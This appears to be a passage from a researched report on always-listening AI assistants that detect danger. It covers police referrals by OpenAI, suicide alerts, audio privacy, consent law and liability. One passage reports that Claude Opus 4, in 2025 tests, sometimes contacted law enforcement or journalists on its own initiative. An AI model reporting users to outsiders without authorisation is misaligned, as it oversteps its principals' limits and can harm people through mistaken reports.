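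How much checking is worthwhile depends on the danger. After a cardiac arrest, a two-minute review would reduce the benefit by 14–20%, so a watch that detects a lost pulse has good reason to call directly. After a thud in the kitchen, letting an operator check over the loudspeaker for two minutes would usually do little harm and could save an ambulance crew a needless trip.

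## Reporting what a person has said

After a thud in the kitchen, an operator speaking through the loudspeaker can often find out within two minutes whether somebody has fallen. It takes much longer to find out whether a man who has just said he will kill his brother means it. A fall has already happened if it happened at all, but a threat or a remark about suicide is evidence of what a person may do tomorrow, in eight months or never. Reporting what a person has said may also harm them. Someone with a broken hip usually wants an ambulance, whereas someone who has made a threat may face a search or an arrest.

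Mistakes are hard to recognize even afterwards. If the police visit the man and he never attacks his brother, either the threat was empty or the visit stopped him, and often nobody can tell which. So a company can't easily work out how many of the threats it reported were real.

### Typed and overheard words

Most experience with such reports comes from chatbots, and typed conversation is easier to interpret than overheard speech. A person who types a message to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has chosen to address it. The words are exact, the account usually shows who wrote them, and earlier messages provide context. An always-listening assistant hears words that people meant for each other. It may mishear "bill him" as "kill him", attribute a guest's remark to the user, or mistake a line from a film for a confession. It also hears bystanders who never opened an account.

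An assistant that listens can hear some evidence that text lacks, such as a laugh, the other person's reply, and whether a fight follows. People also type many alarming things that aren't threats. A novelist writing about a murder, for example, may type more about killing in a week than someone who is planning one. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) mentions fictional, historical, political and personal talk of violence, which ChatGPT has to distinguish from real danger.

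Some dangers become visible only over time, so OpenAI gives ChatGPT short safety summaries of earlier context. OpenAI rated these summaries 4.34 out of 5 on average for factual accuracy. That may be good enough for choosing a gentler reply, but an error about what someone said last month could do real damage in a report to the police. A household assistant would have to keep notes on weeks of family conversation to detect the same kinds of danger.

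### How OpenAI decides whom to report

OpenAI uses software to scan conversations and users' behaviour for signs of danger. Trained reviewers assess whatever it flags, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user, or pass the case to investigators, who look deeper and rate the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies law enforcement.

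The reviewers see only what the software flags, so they can dismiss false alarms but can't catch anything it misses. Users can appeal a ban, and OpenAI can restore an account it closed by mistake, but it can't take back what it has told the police.

OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. Its 2026 description of the process again mentions police referrals only for harm to others.

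### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an attack at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in British Columbia killed eight people, including an educator and five children aged 11 to 13. It wounded 27 others, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. OpenAI's software had flagged the account, and according to a lawsuit that Michigan Public (2026) covered, the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". Human reviewers considered whether the account broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the user but made no referral because they did not find "credible and imminent planning".

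The software had therefore identified the right person, and reviewers had considered the matter serious enough to close the account. But the case did not meet the threshold for telling anyone else.

The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT either. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching returning users had missed, and passed it to the police. A ban without a report can leave everyone knowing less, because the person can continue under a new name or with another chatbot, where nobody connects the new conversations with the old ones.

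O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had refined its criteria "several months ago" with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. The new criteria allow a referral even if a user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. If OpenAI discovered the June 2025 account now, it would refer the account under these criteria.

If OpenAI loosened the criteria before the attack, as "several months ago" suggests, it could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. O'Leary does not mention it doing so. Rechecking those accounts would have been a much smaller task than scanning current conversations, since reviewers had already read them.

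A referral might not have prevented the attack. The police would have received it about eight months before the attack, and would have needed legal grounds to act and a way to follow the case for most of a year. O'Leary also judged the old account knowing what its owner went on to do. A fairer test would mix the June 2025 conversations with those of other banned users and ask reviewers who don't know the outcomes which ones they would report.

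### What the looser criteria change

Few people who plan an attack will tell a chatbot whom they mean to attack, how and when, so criteria that require all three will miss many of them. Looser criteria make it easier to report these people, but also the far larger number who write about rage or guns without planning anything. Because attackers are so rare, most of the additional reports are likely to be false alarms, even if the reviewers are skilled.

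It has also become less clear what OpenAI means by "imminent". The company still says that it reports imminent and credible risks, yet it would now report an account that it closed about eight months before the attack. Perhaps reviewers would see signs that an attack was close when it was not. Or perhaps OpenAI now counts a danger as imminent even if it is months away, which would affect whom it reports. A person with a steady 0.1% chance of attacking in any given week has about a 3% chance of doing so within eight months. With a threshold of 1%, OpenAI would report this person to the police if it looked eight months ahead, but not if it looked only one week ahead.

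Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. OpenAI says its service has over a billion weekly users, so this is roughly one referral for every five million users. The low rate could mean that the threshold for referral is still high, that the software misses a lot, or that few users are dangerous.

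The company gave no figure for earlier quarters, so outsiders can't tell how many referrals the looser criteria have added. It also didn't give the number of arrests or the countries involved. It has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing referral counts by country. For judging the threshold, it would be more useful to know how often police found a weapon or a plan after a referral, and how many people attacked someone after reviewers had decided against referring them.

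Rijo also describes a case that OpenAI cited as evidence that referrals help. A 36-year-old farmer in Brazil allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only his own messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

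The referral may have saved a child's life if the farmer meant what he wrote, but if he didn't, he lost almost two months of freedom over words he typed to a machine. The missing replies could help a court decide which is true, because they would show whether he was pressing for practical advice or going along with a story. A company that reports a user should therefore send both sides of the conversation. The dates show that the farmer was in custody by about 20 June, so his case cannot be one of the 200 from the third quarter.

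OpenAI is adding responses that are less severe than a referral. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on seriously harming someone, and the company may pause the account if this happens several times, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. Wrongly ending a chat does little harm to an innocent user. But ending a chat with a dangerous user may keep them from revealing more, or keep ChatGPT from calming them down.

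### Alerts to parents

OpenAI may contact family or friends when a user seems suicidal. It started with parents in September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts, a small team reviews any possible self-harm the software detects. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, the parent gets an email, a text message or an alert on their phone. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) acknowledges that some alerts will be false and argues that this is better than staying silent. The company was also working out when to contact emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent.

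Parents now also get alerts about possible eating disorders and, since July 2026, when a teenager's account is closed over violence. They learn the kind of concern but can't read the conversation. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts, and the parent finds out if the teenager does.

Tests in 2026 suggest that these alerts miss a lot. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, but no alerts came. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The institute infers that the alerts depend more on accumulated history than on how serious a message is.

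Other explanations are possible. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* warns that alerts may not work for the first few hours after two accounts are linked, and reviewers may have recognized some conversations as tests. But a parent who links accounts because a child already seems desperate needs the alerts to work that evening. Waiting for a pattern reduces false alarms about teenagers who are quoting a song or having one bad night, but it misses a child who mentions suicide only once.

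### Trusted Contact

In May 2026, OpenAI extended the idea to adults with an optional feature called Trusted Contact. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), if the software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained reviewers then assess the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message.

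The sample message in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* gives the contact only a general reason, that the user discussed suicide "in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern". It includes a request to reach out and a warning that the system may have misunderstood, but no part of the chat. The message therefore conveys the kind of uncertainty that was lost in the Baltimore County case.

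The contact then has to decide what to do based on very little information. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises asking plainly about suicide, listening without judgement, and calling the emergency services if the person is in immediate danger. It also tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe. Even if that is true, a sister who gets such a message at midnight and can't reach her brother will probably feel responsible.

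The advance notice works a little like a check-in. ChatGPT tells the user before any human reviews the conversation for this purpose, so no user first learns of the alert from a worried friend. But users can remove their contact at any time, and someone determined to die could presumably remove theirs during the review. OpenAI seems to accept this risk to keep the user's consent. If an always-listening assistant spoke the notice aloud, it might also reveal the user's state to everyone in the room.

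A feature that people must set up in advance helps only those who know about it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that, in September 2026, its reporter had never seen the feature mentioned, and neither had her editor or several other users. A colleague opened a new account and got no notice of it either. When the colleague asked the chatbot about the feature by voice, it suggested she was thinking of another app and corrected itself only after the reporter insisted. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers.

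The feature did not work in voice conversations, although OpenAI was working on that. For typed chats, the company said that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to users who are struggling. That is a poor moment to ask them to choose a contact because, as Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, pointed out, people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others, so they may be reluctant to name anyone. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University would prefer to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the steps simple, and people in her organisation's focus groups, who had experienced suicidal thoughts, wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly.

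### Unrequested rescues

OpenAI's alerts bring the police to a suicidal person's door only if the parent or friend calls them. Crisis lines have also had to decide for decades whether to call emergency services. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016) studied 491 calls to the American suicide prevention line from people whom counsellors judged to be at imminent risk. Counsellors got the caller to cooperate in staying safe in about three quarters of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter.

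So counsellors could usually avoid an unrequested rescue, even with the callers who worried them most. The study relied on counsellors' own records of the calls and can't show whether the rescues saved lives. Finding out would require comparing similar callers with and without a rescue, which is difficult because counsellors send help to the people they think are in most danger.

A visit can also do harm. The Washington Post counted 178 cases between 2019 and 2021 in which American police shot dead someone they had come to help. The cases came from many kinds of calls, and most visits involve no violence. But sending armed officers to a person who may want to die is risky, particularly if there is a weapon in the home. Where a mental health team can go instead, an unrequested visit is less risky, so the threshold for one can be lower.

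### Whether people confide less

Some people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear the consequences. Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had concealed such thoughts from their therapists. About 70% feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all a forced stay in hospital. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were smaller or better explained. The study included only clients who had concealed their thoughts, so it can't show how common such concealment is.

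The best-known evidence on reporting threats against others comes from American laws that followed the Tarasoff judgment and required therapists to warn potential victims. Edwards (2014) compared states over time and estimated that these laws raised homicides by 5%. Perhaps patients stopped talking about violence, or therapists avoided patients who might be violent. The estimate seems large, given how few killers are in therapy, and states that passed such laws may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that a duty to report could cause deaths as well as prevent them.

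Nobody has shown that the same happens with chatbots. After OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might report users to the police, Futurism collected angry reactions, including one from a public defender who worried about lawyers using AI to work on criminal cases, but these reactions don't show that people changed what they typed. NPR estimated from figures OpenAI released that autumn that more than a million people a week were discussing suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. Many users were therefore still confiding in it, though the figure doesn't count any who had stopped.

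The effect could be stronger at home. A person can choose not to type something to ChatGPT, but to keep a remark from an always-listening speaker, they would have to avoid saying it to their partner. If families learn that a quarrel may bring the police, some will switch the assistant off during quarrels, when it might be most useful.

### Who decides

A company reviewer can read the conversation, compare it with many others and apply the same criteria to everyone, but has never met the person and works for a company with its own interests. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge allege OpenAI's global affairs team overruled advice to alert the police, and that OpenAI denies this. Whatever the courts find, staff who handle a company's public image should have no part in deciding whether a threat is credible.

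A contact the user has chosen knows the user much better and can talk to them. A brother may know that his sister always jokes about death, or that she has never done so before. He also has some authority to act, because she picked him. Alerting a contact works well when the danger is suicide but badly when it is violence, since the contact may be the person under threat or may want to protect the user from the police.

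The model could also decide by itself whether to report, which would be the fastest option and would mean that no stranger reads the conversation. In tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted law enforcement or journalists about apparent wrongdoing when it had the tools to do so and instructions to take initiative. In its constitution for Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic accepts in principle that a model might report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission after exhausting other options. But for now Anthropic wants Claude to rule this out, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for dealing with such reports.

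Claude may still tell the user about its concerns, refuse to continue, or use a reporting channel that someone with the proper authority has opened. If an owner set up an assistant to phone their daughter after a fall, the assistant would be using such a channel when it called her. If it overheard the owner admit to tax fraud and emailed the authorities, it would be acting without permission. When a life is at risk, Claude should always be willing to direct the user to the emergency services.

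Anthropic's caution makes even more sense for a device in the home. A human reviewer who misunderstands a joke harms one person, but a model could make the same mistake in every home where people tell that kind of joke. People could also trigger false reports on purpose. Hoaxers already phone in false emergencies to send armed police to someone's address, and if an assistant reported threats on its own, a visitor would only have to say something that sounded like a threat near the device.

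### A lower or a higher threshold

The case for a lower threshold is that deaths can't be undone. If preventing an attack does 1,000 times as much good as a needless referral does harm, then under the basic rule a company should refer anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of attacking. If the police can prevent only one in ten of the attacks they hear about in advance, the threshold rises to about 1%. Even then, 99 of every 100 people at the threshold would never have attacked anyone.

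Those 99 people are a reason to set a higher threshold. They gain nothing from the report and have not agreed to it, unlike a user who accepts false fall alarms for their own safety. The ratio of 1,000 may also be too high, since a false alarm can lead to a short conversation with an officer or to 54 days in custody. And if only one referral in 100 were justified, police would probably respond to referrals late, as they do to burglar alarms.

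Each company currently decides for itself when to report what a user has said. The Government of British Columbia has called for Canada-wide standards with clear reporting thresholds for all AI companies. Common rules would at least let users know in advance what a company will report. But the rules should limit needless reports as well as missed ones, because a company penalized only for missed reports will report almost everything.

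As with falls, each level of intervention needs its own threshold. Referring someone to the police requires much better evidence than asking a gentle question. Overheard speech will rarely provide it, because the assistant may misidentify the speaker, mishear the words or misread the tone. If it hears "I'll kill you" in a quarrel, it should keep listening. If it then hears a blow and a cry for help, the case for calling the police is far stronger, because the assistant no longer has to predict what somebody will do.

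## What listening for danger costs in privacy

An assistant that keeps listening after it hears "I'll kill you" also hears the rest of the quarrel, most of which has nothing to do with danger. Gathering the evidence that prevents false alarms often intrudes on privacy in this way. The assistant may need the last few minutes of speech to recognize a rehearsal, or notes on months of conversations to recognize a running joke between friends. How much privacy people lose depends on what happens to the sound at each stage, from the microphone to a company's servers and sometimes the police.

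### The microphone and the buffer

The assistant can hear a fall only if its microphone is on, so users can protect their privacy at this stage only by excluding certain rooms or hours. Someone who keeps the assistant out of the bathroom, for instance, gives up its help in a room where people often slip.

The device first holds sound briefly in a buffer. Apple's newest watches keep this buffer in an isolated part of the chip that neither apps nor the operating system can read, and they delete the sound once they have processed it. A fall detector could work within the same limits. It needs a few seconds of sound to recognize a thud, and can then delete the sound and keep only the time of the thud and whether footsteps followed.

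Speech is harder to reduce in this way. An assistant could replace ten minutes of conversation with a note that two friends were joking about their boss. But the note would still be a record of a private conversation, and it would leave out their tone of voice.

### Removing speech on the device

A detector doesn't need speech to recognize thuds, smoke alarms and breaking glass, so engineers have tried several ways to remove speech from the audio. One method records at a very low sampling rate. Another filters out frequencies from 300 to 8,000 hertz, which carry most of speech but also much of a scream. A third uses a small model to find and delete speech, but any speech the model misses stays in the audio.

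Removing the words from a recording still leaves information about the speaker. *FeatureSense* (Chhaglani, Gomasta and colleagues, 2025) showed that software can infer age, gender and ethnicity from sound after a filter has masked the speech. It warns that someone could choose a home to burgle by detecting from the sound that a child or an older person was there alone. This risk is relevant to fall detectors because many of their buyers are older people who live alone.

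Software built by Chhaglani and colleagues passes on only simple measurements of sound, such as its loudness and how much it resembles noise. It leaked 60.6% less information about speakers than existing methods. Classifiers using these measurements reached accuracies of 81.2%, 85.3% and 97.1% on three standard collections of sounds. This is promising for detecting alarms and breaking glass, although accuracy on a collection of clips doesn't show how many false alarms a home would get. The software can't detect a spoken threat, because it was built for tasks that require neither the words nor the speaker's identity.

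A manufacturer also needs to know whether its filter works in real homes. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a check that runs several speech recognizers on the filtered sound. If they produce the same words, those words are probably still intelligible, and if they disagree, the filter has probably destroyed them. The check doesn't need a transcript of the original speech, so a device could run it during use and filter more strongly when words get through. However, the device would have to try to transcribe its owner's conversations to check whether anyone else could.

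### Deciding what to upload

In many two-stage designs, the larger model runs on the company's servers, so the small local model determines which sound leaves the home. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, reverse-engineered the software of an Amazon Echo to see how this worked for wake words. The Echo's local model gave each possible wake word a score from 0 to 1. The Echo uploaded sound only if the score was above a threshold, which was 0.57 normally and 0.43 while the speaker was playing music. The uploaded sound started about half a second before the supposed wake word.

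Amazon's larger model then checked for the wake word and stopped the upload if it found none, but by then the Echo had already sent one or two seconds of sound out of the home. If the larger model also accepted the false trigger, the Echo could upload ten seconds or more. Depending on the wake word, the larger model accepted about half of the accidental triggers, although Microsoft's servers accepted only eight of 197.

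The local model also limits how many dangers the system can detect. If it passes on 80% of serious falls and the larger model on the server recognizes 95% of those, together they detect 76%. Even a perfect server model could not raise this above 80%.

A more sensitive local model would miss fewer falls but upload more of the household's sound. In an invented example, a user has one serious fall a year. A sensitive setting passes on 99% of falls and also uploads 20 harmless 15-second clips a day, or about 30 hours of sound a year. A strict setting passes on 80% of falls and uploads one harmless clip a day, or about an hour and a half a year. The sensitive setting therefore passes on one extra fall every five years or so, and uploads about 150 more hours of sound in that time. For a frail user who falls ten times as often, it uploads about 15 more hours for each extra fall it passes on. Such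 a user may well accept this, though visitors might not.

The loss of privacy also depends on how the company protects what it receives. Apple says it can't read the text that Siri Recap sends to its servers, and it lets outside researchers check the system. According to Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026), one researcher found a flaw and received $150,000 for reporting it. That is some evidence that the checks are real and that the protection isn't perfect. A more powerful computer in the home would avoid the upload, but it would cost more and might be too slow for urgent dangers.

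### How often speakers wake by accident

The best measurements of how often a local model uploads sound by mistake come from research on wake words. Schönherr and colleagues played 13 days of television, news and recorded speech to 11 speakers in a soundproof chamber. Among the English-language assistants, accidental triggers ranged from eight for Apple's HomePod to 197 for a speaker with Microsoft's Cortana. "A lesson" triggered Alexa, and "a city" triggered Siri. About six hours of noise without speech or music triggered none of the speakers. A danger detector would probably do worse on such noise, since it has to react to bangs and crashes.

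Most of the speakers lit up whenever they sent sound, so an attentive user could have noticed. The exception was a Xiaomi speaker that seemed to upload near misses without switching on its light.

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of television to seven speakers, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. The highest rate they report, 0.95 accidental activations an hour, comes from one Echo model with the wake word "Echo" during the teen drama *Riverdale*. Over all 12 shows, the speaker that woke most often in the American tests had 54 distinct activations, or at most 0.4 an hour. Most activations lasted a few seconds, but on some devices one in ten lasted ten seconds or more.

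Dubois and colleagues recorded 51 HomePod activations, while Schönherr and colleagues counted eight. One likely reason is that Schönherr's team counted only triggers that recurred in at least one of ten replays, and most of the activations Dubois's team recorded were hard to reproduce.

At 0.4 an hour, five hours of talk and television a day would cause about 730 accidental activations a year. If half of them led to ten-second uploads, the company would receive about an hour of audio a year that nobody meant to send. Both tests are more than six years old, and companies have changed their software since, so today's rates may be very different.

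These mistakes have led to large settlements. In January 2026, Google agreed to pay $68 million to users who said its assistant had mistaken other words for its wake words and recorded private conversations, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). Google denied wrongdoing, and the deal needed a judge's approval. Apple had reached a similar $95 million settlement in December 2024.

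### Human review, storage and the police

A human reviewer can correct some of the software's mistakes, but only by listening to what happened in the home. The lawsuit against Apple followed 2019 allegations by a contractor who checked whether users had meant to activate Siri. According to Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?*, the contractor said accidental activations routinely captured sensitive audio.

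During an alarm, an operator may need only the last few seconds of sound and a way to speak to the user. Developers need far more audio to improve the detector. They could ask users to donate clips, which would respect consent but produce a biased collection. Few people would donate a recording of their partner attacking them, so the detector might improve least at recognizing domestic violence.

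After most alarms, the assistant could store only the time, the type of sound, the estimated probability of danger and the user's answer. That would be enough to count false alarms and check calibration. But if the assistant deletes the sound, nobody can later check what was said in a quarrel. A victim might want the recording as evidence, but an abusive partner who knows the password might use it to find out whom the victim has confided in. When the alarm was about a threat, the user should be able to choose between deleting the recording and keeping a copy that only they or a trusted friend can open.

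Police can demand any recording that a company keeps. Arkansas prosecutors sought recordings from an Amazon Echo after a death in 2015, and Amazon resisted until the defendant, who owned the speaker, agreed to release them. The prosecutors later dropped the murder charge. Apple keeps no audio to hand over, and it can't read the encrypted summaries stored in its cloud. But the owner can save a summary indefinitely or export it to another app, and police who search an unlocked phone could read it. Apple warns that the summaries may be inaccurate, so one could mislead investigators about someone who never knew it existed.

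A user who agrees to an emergency call may also share more than they realize. Constantin (2026) reports in *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* that the Seattle Fire Department has run software from the Danish company Corti on its emergency medical calls since December 2023. The city did not disclose this to the public or review it under its surveillance ordinance. The maker of a home assistant can't promise much in its privacy notice about what happens to a call after a dispatcher answers.

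### Testing the Apple Watch around other people

Most safeguards protect the owner of the device. For *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, Cox (2026) tested what happens to everyone else by wearing a watch with the test version of Siri Recap over Thanksgiving weekend and in a café. The watch summarised Cox's chat with a barista without the barista's knowledge. It also summarised the barista's conversations with other customers while Cox sat in a corner typing. The summaries covered their holiday plans, what a group of friends had done while drunk, and the city where someone's girlfriend's family lived. At home, the watch captured Cox's partner's therapy session and parts of a phone call the partner took in another room.

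Apple says Siri Recap prioritizes conversations the wearer is taking part in, using signals such as how long and how clearly people speak. In the café, those signals evidently failed to distinguish the wearer's conversations from other people's. One reporter's test of unfinished software can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a local filter can let through the speech it should exclude.

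Apple's other safeguards for bystanders are limited. Live Rewind plays a chime when the wearer asks for the last 15 seconds, even if the watch is on silent. Siri Recap gives people nearby no such cue (Rijo, 2026, *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations*). Apple doesn't label speakers, but a summary may include any names they mention. Under-18s can't use either feature, though an adult's watch can still summarise what a child says. Apple also asks wearers to consider people whose conversations may be private, which leaves the decision to the person who benefits from the feature.

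Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told Whittaker that Apple's approach does little for anyone except its customers. Smart glasses raise the same problem. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a research survey, notes that existing ways of asking for consent mainly serve the device's user, and that extending them to bystanders is a separate design problem.

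A note-taking assistant could better protect bystanders' privacy by keeping only the voices of people who have agreed to be recorded. A danger detector can't do this so easily, because the threat may come from someone who hasn't agreed. A better rule would be to analyse a visitor's speech only on the device, keep no notes on it, and delete it within seconds unless the estimated danger passes a threshold. The assistant would then have no record of how a visitor usually jokes, so it would raise more false alarms about visitors than about the family. To limit the harm, it could require stronger evidence before telling anyone else what a visitor said.

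Hosts could also tell guests about the assistant and offer to switch it off. This is ordinary courtesy, and switching it off adds little risk when a guest is there to help after a fall. But a user who is afraid of a visitor may want the assistant on, and may not be safe if the visitor knows about it.

### Consent to recording in the United States

American federal law generally allows people to record a conversation if they take part in it or if one participant agrees. About a dozen states, including California and Washington, require everyone's consent for at least some private conversations. Cox's chat with the barista would satisfy the federal rule, because Cox took part in it. Nobody in the partner's therapy session or phone call had agreed to the watch listening, so even the federal rule may not protect the wearer. The café customers have a weaker claim, since people who talk where strangers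 can hear them may have no legally protected expectation of privacy.

Federal law defines interception as acquiring the contents of a conversation with a device, whether or not anyone keeps the sound. Apple stresses that its watches don't record audio, but not recording may not be enough to avoid interception. A transcript or summary could count as acquiring the contents. A detector that recognizes only thuds and smoke alarms carries less legal risk because it obtains no information about what people said.

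Some states make exceptions for danger. Washington lets one participant record a conversation about an emergency, or one that conveys a threat of bodily harm. California lets a participant record to obtain evidence that they reasonably believe relates to a violent felony by another participant. These exceptions would help someone who starts recording after a threat. They fit an always-listening assistant less well, because it has to analyse ordinary conversation to find the threat.

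State officials have begun to respond to the Apple Watch features, though less forcefully than the headline *State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch's Always Listening AI Features* (Cox, 2026) suggests. New Hampshire's justice department said it was reviewing the features and had been in contact with Apple. The Illinois attorney general's office invited affected consumers to file complaints, and California's did not reply. An advocate at Public Citizen, a consumer group, also raised the features at a meeting of about 80 state lawmakers and staff.

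For now, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Watch owners face a legal gray area when using Audio Intelligence* (2026), owners are responsible for complying with differing state laws. Few are likely to check the law each time they cross a state line. In states where everyone in a conversation has to consent, a manufacturer could use the watch's location to turn off speech analysis or have the watch ask for consent aloud. A fall detector that uses only movement could stay on everywhere.

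### Data protection in the European Union

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to people who process personal data for a purely personal or household activity. This exemption probably covers someone whose speaker listens for falls in their own kitchen, but is less likely to cover someone whose watch summarises strangers' conversations in a café. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a Czech homeowner could not rely on the same exemption in an earlier law because his security camera also filmed the public street. The court added that his interest in protecting his family's life, health and property could count in his favour.

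The exemption does not cover a company that processes the household's sound on its servers. The company needs a legal ground, and one ground in the GDPR is that the processing is necessary to protect someone's vital interests, which essentially means their life. This would support sending an unconscious user's location to an ambulance service. For health data, the ground applies only if the person can't consent, which would also be true of an unconscious user.

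Vital interests are a much weaker basis for monitoring every conversation in case one turns out to be dangerous, because almost all of the time, nobody's life is at risk. The company would need another ground for monitoring at those times, such as the user's consent, but visitors have not given theirs. It might argue that its legitimate interest in safety outweighs the intrusion on visitors, and that argument would be more convincing if it kept no data about them. But legitimate interest isn't enough for health data, such as an inference from a visitor's cough or confused speech. Analysing sound only on the device would avoid some of these difficulties, because the company would receive no data about visitors unless there was an alarm.

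Apple is not offering Siri Recap or Live Rewind in the EU at first. Apple gives no reason on its support page, so the delay is not evidence that the features would break EU law.

### Flock's microphones in public places

Flock Safety, an American company best known for its licence plate cameras, also sells gunshot-detecting microphones to police. In October 2025, Guariglia warned in an EFF article, *Flock's Gunshot Detection Microphones Will Start Listening for Human Voices* (2025), that Flock was about to use the microphones to detect "human distress" too. Guariglia called the product troubling and said it could cause problems for cities that adopted it. In July 2026, Flock announced that it would end the pilot, a decision that *Victory! Flock Ends Rollout of Audio "Distress Detection" of Human Voices* (Guariglia, 2026) described as a reversal.

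There is a reasonable case for such a detector. Someone being attacked in the street may be able to scream but not reach a phone, and passers-by may not call for help. The microphones are already in place, so adding screams to the sounds they detect would cost far less than installing a new system.

The case against using street microphones to detect screams is stronger. Most ShotSpotter gunshot alerts in Chicago led police to no documented evidence of a gun crime. A scream detector would probably do worse, because people scream in the street while playing, celebrating and arguing far more often than they fire guns there. Each false alarm could bring armed officers to people who were only being noisy. The microphones would also have to analyse the voices of passers-by, who can't switch the microphones off or agree to them in advance, as the owner of a home assistant can.

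New sounds are easy to add to a detector, which is also a privacy risk. A city may accept microphones because they respond only to gunshots, but a later software update can make them respond to voices. At home, a speaker that a family bought to detect smoke alarms could begin to analyse quarrels. Detection of each new kind of danger should be off until users separately agree to it.

### Whether people speak differently

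People who know a device is listening may say less. There is very little direct evidence of this from homes. In *I, Robot?* (2025), a researcher building a personalised communication aid logged their own speech for seven months and kept a diary. Within two weeks, they noticed they were increasingly avoiding certain words, phrases and tones. This is one person's experience, and they knew their words would become training data. A family might stop noticing a speaker that keeps no recordings.

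If families do censor themselves, the assistant will also miss more real dangers. Researchers could test for self-censorship by giving households an assistant that listens during randomly chosen weeks and is visibly switched off in the others. They would have to measure speech in both kinds of week without adding a second listener that affects what people say just as much. A sensor that counted only minutes of talk would intrude less than a recorder, but it could not show which subjects people had begun to avoid.

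## Who is liable for a miss or a false alarm

An always-listening assistant can harm people by staying silent in an emergency or by sending the police to the wrong person. Courts have decided very few cases about AI systems that detect danger, so lawyers argue from older rules about bystanders, therapists, alarm companies and defective products. Under these rules, a company that has promised to detect danger is usually more likely to have to pay for missing a danger that injures someone than for raising a false alarm.

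### No general duty to rescue

In the common law of England and the United States, a stranger generally has no duty to rescue anyone. If a passerby watches an adult drown in a pond without throwing a rope, the family can't win damages. Section 314 of the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law on civil wrongs, states that knowing another person needs help does not by itself create a duty to give it. If a speaker made only to play music picks up the sound of a user falling, its manufacturer is probably not liable to the user when the speaker does nothing.

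German law is stricter. Under section 323c of the criminal code, a person who fails to give necessary and reasonable help in an accident or emergency can go to prison for up to a year. Under section 138, people can go to prison for up to five years if they credibly learn of a planned murder, or certain other serious crimes, in time to prevent it and tell neither the authorities nor the person under threat.

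An employee in Germany who read a credible murder plan in a user's conversation could commit a crime by not reporting it. Software alone probably cannot "learn" of a plan in the sense German law requires, so a company could protect its staff from liability by keeping them from reading users' conversations.

### Therapists, volunteers and products

Three of the common law's exceptions to the rule matter for an assistant. The first is a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. In 1969, a patient told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a woman whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained the patient but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later the patient killed her.

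In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists who recognize, or should recognize, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, they may have to warn the victim, tell the police or do something else. The patient's psychologist had already called the police before the patient killed Tatiana Tarasoff, so a duty only to call the police would not have saved her.

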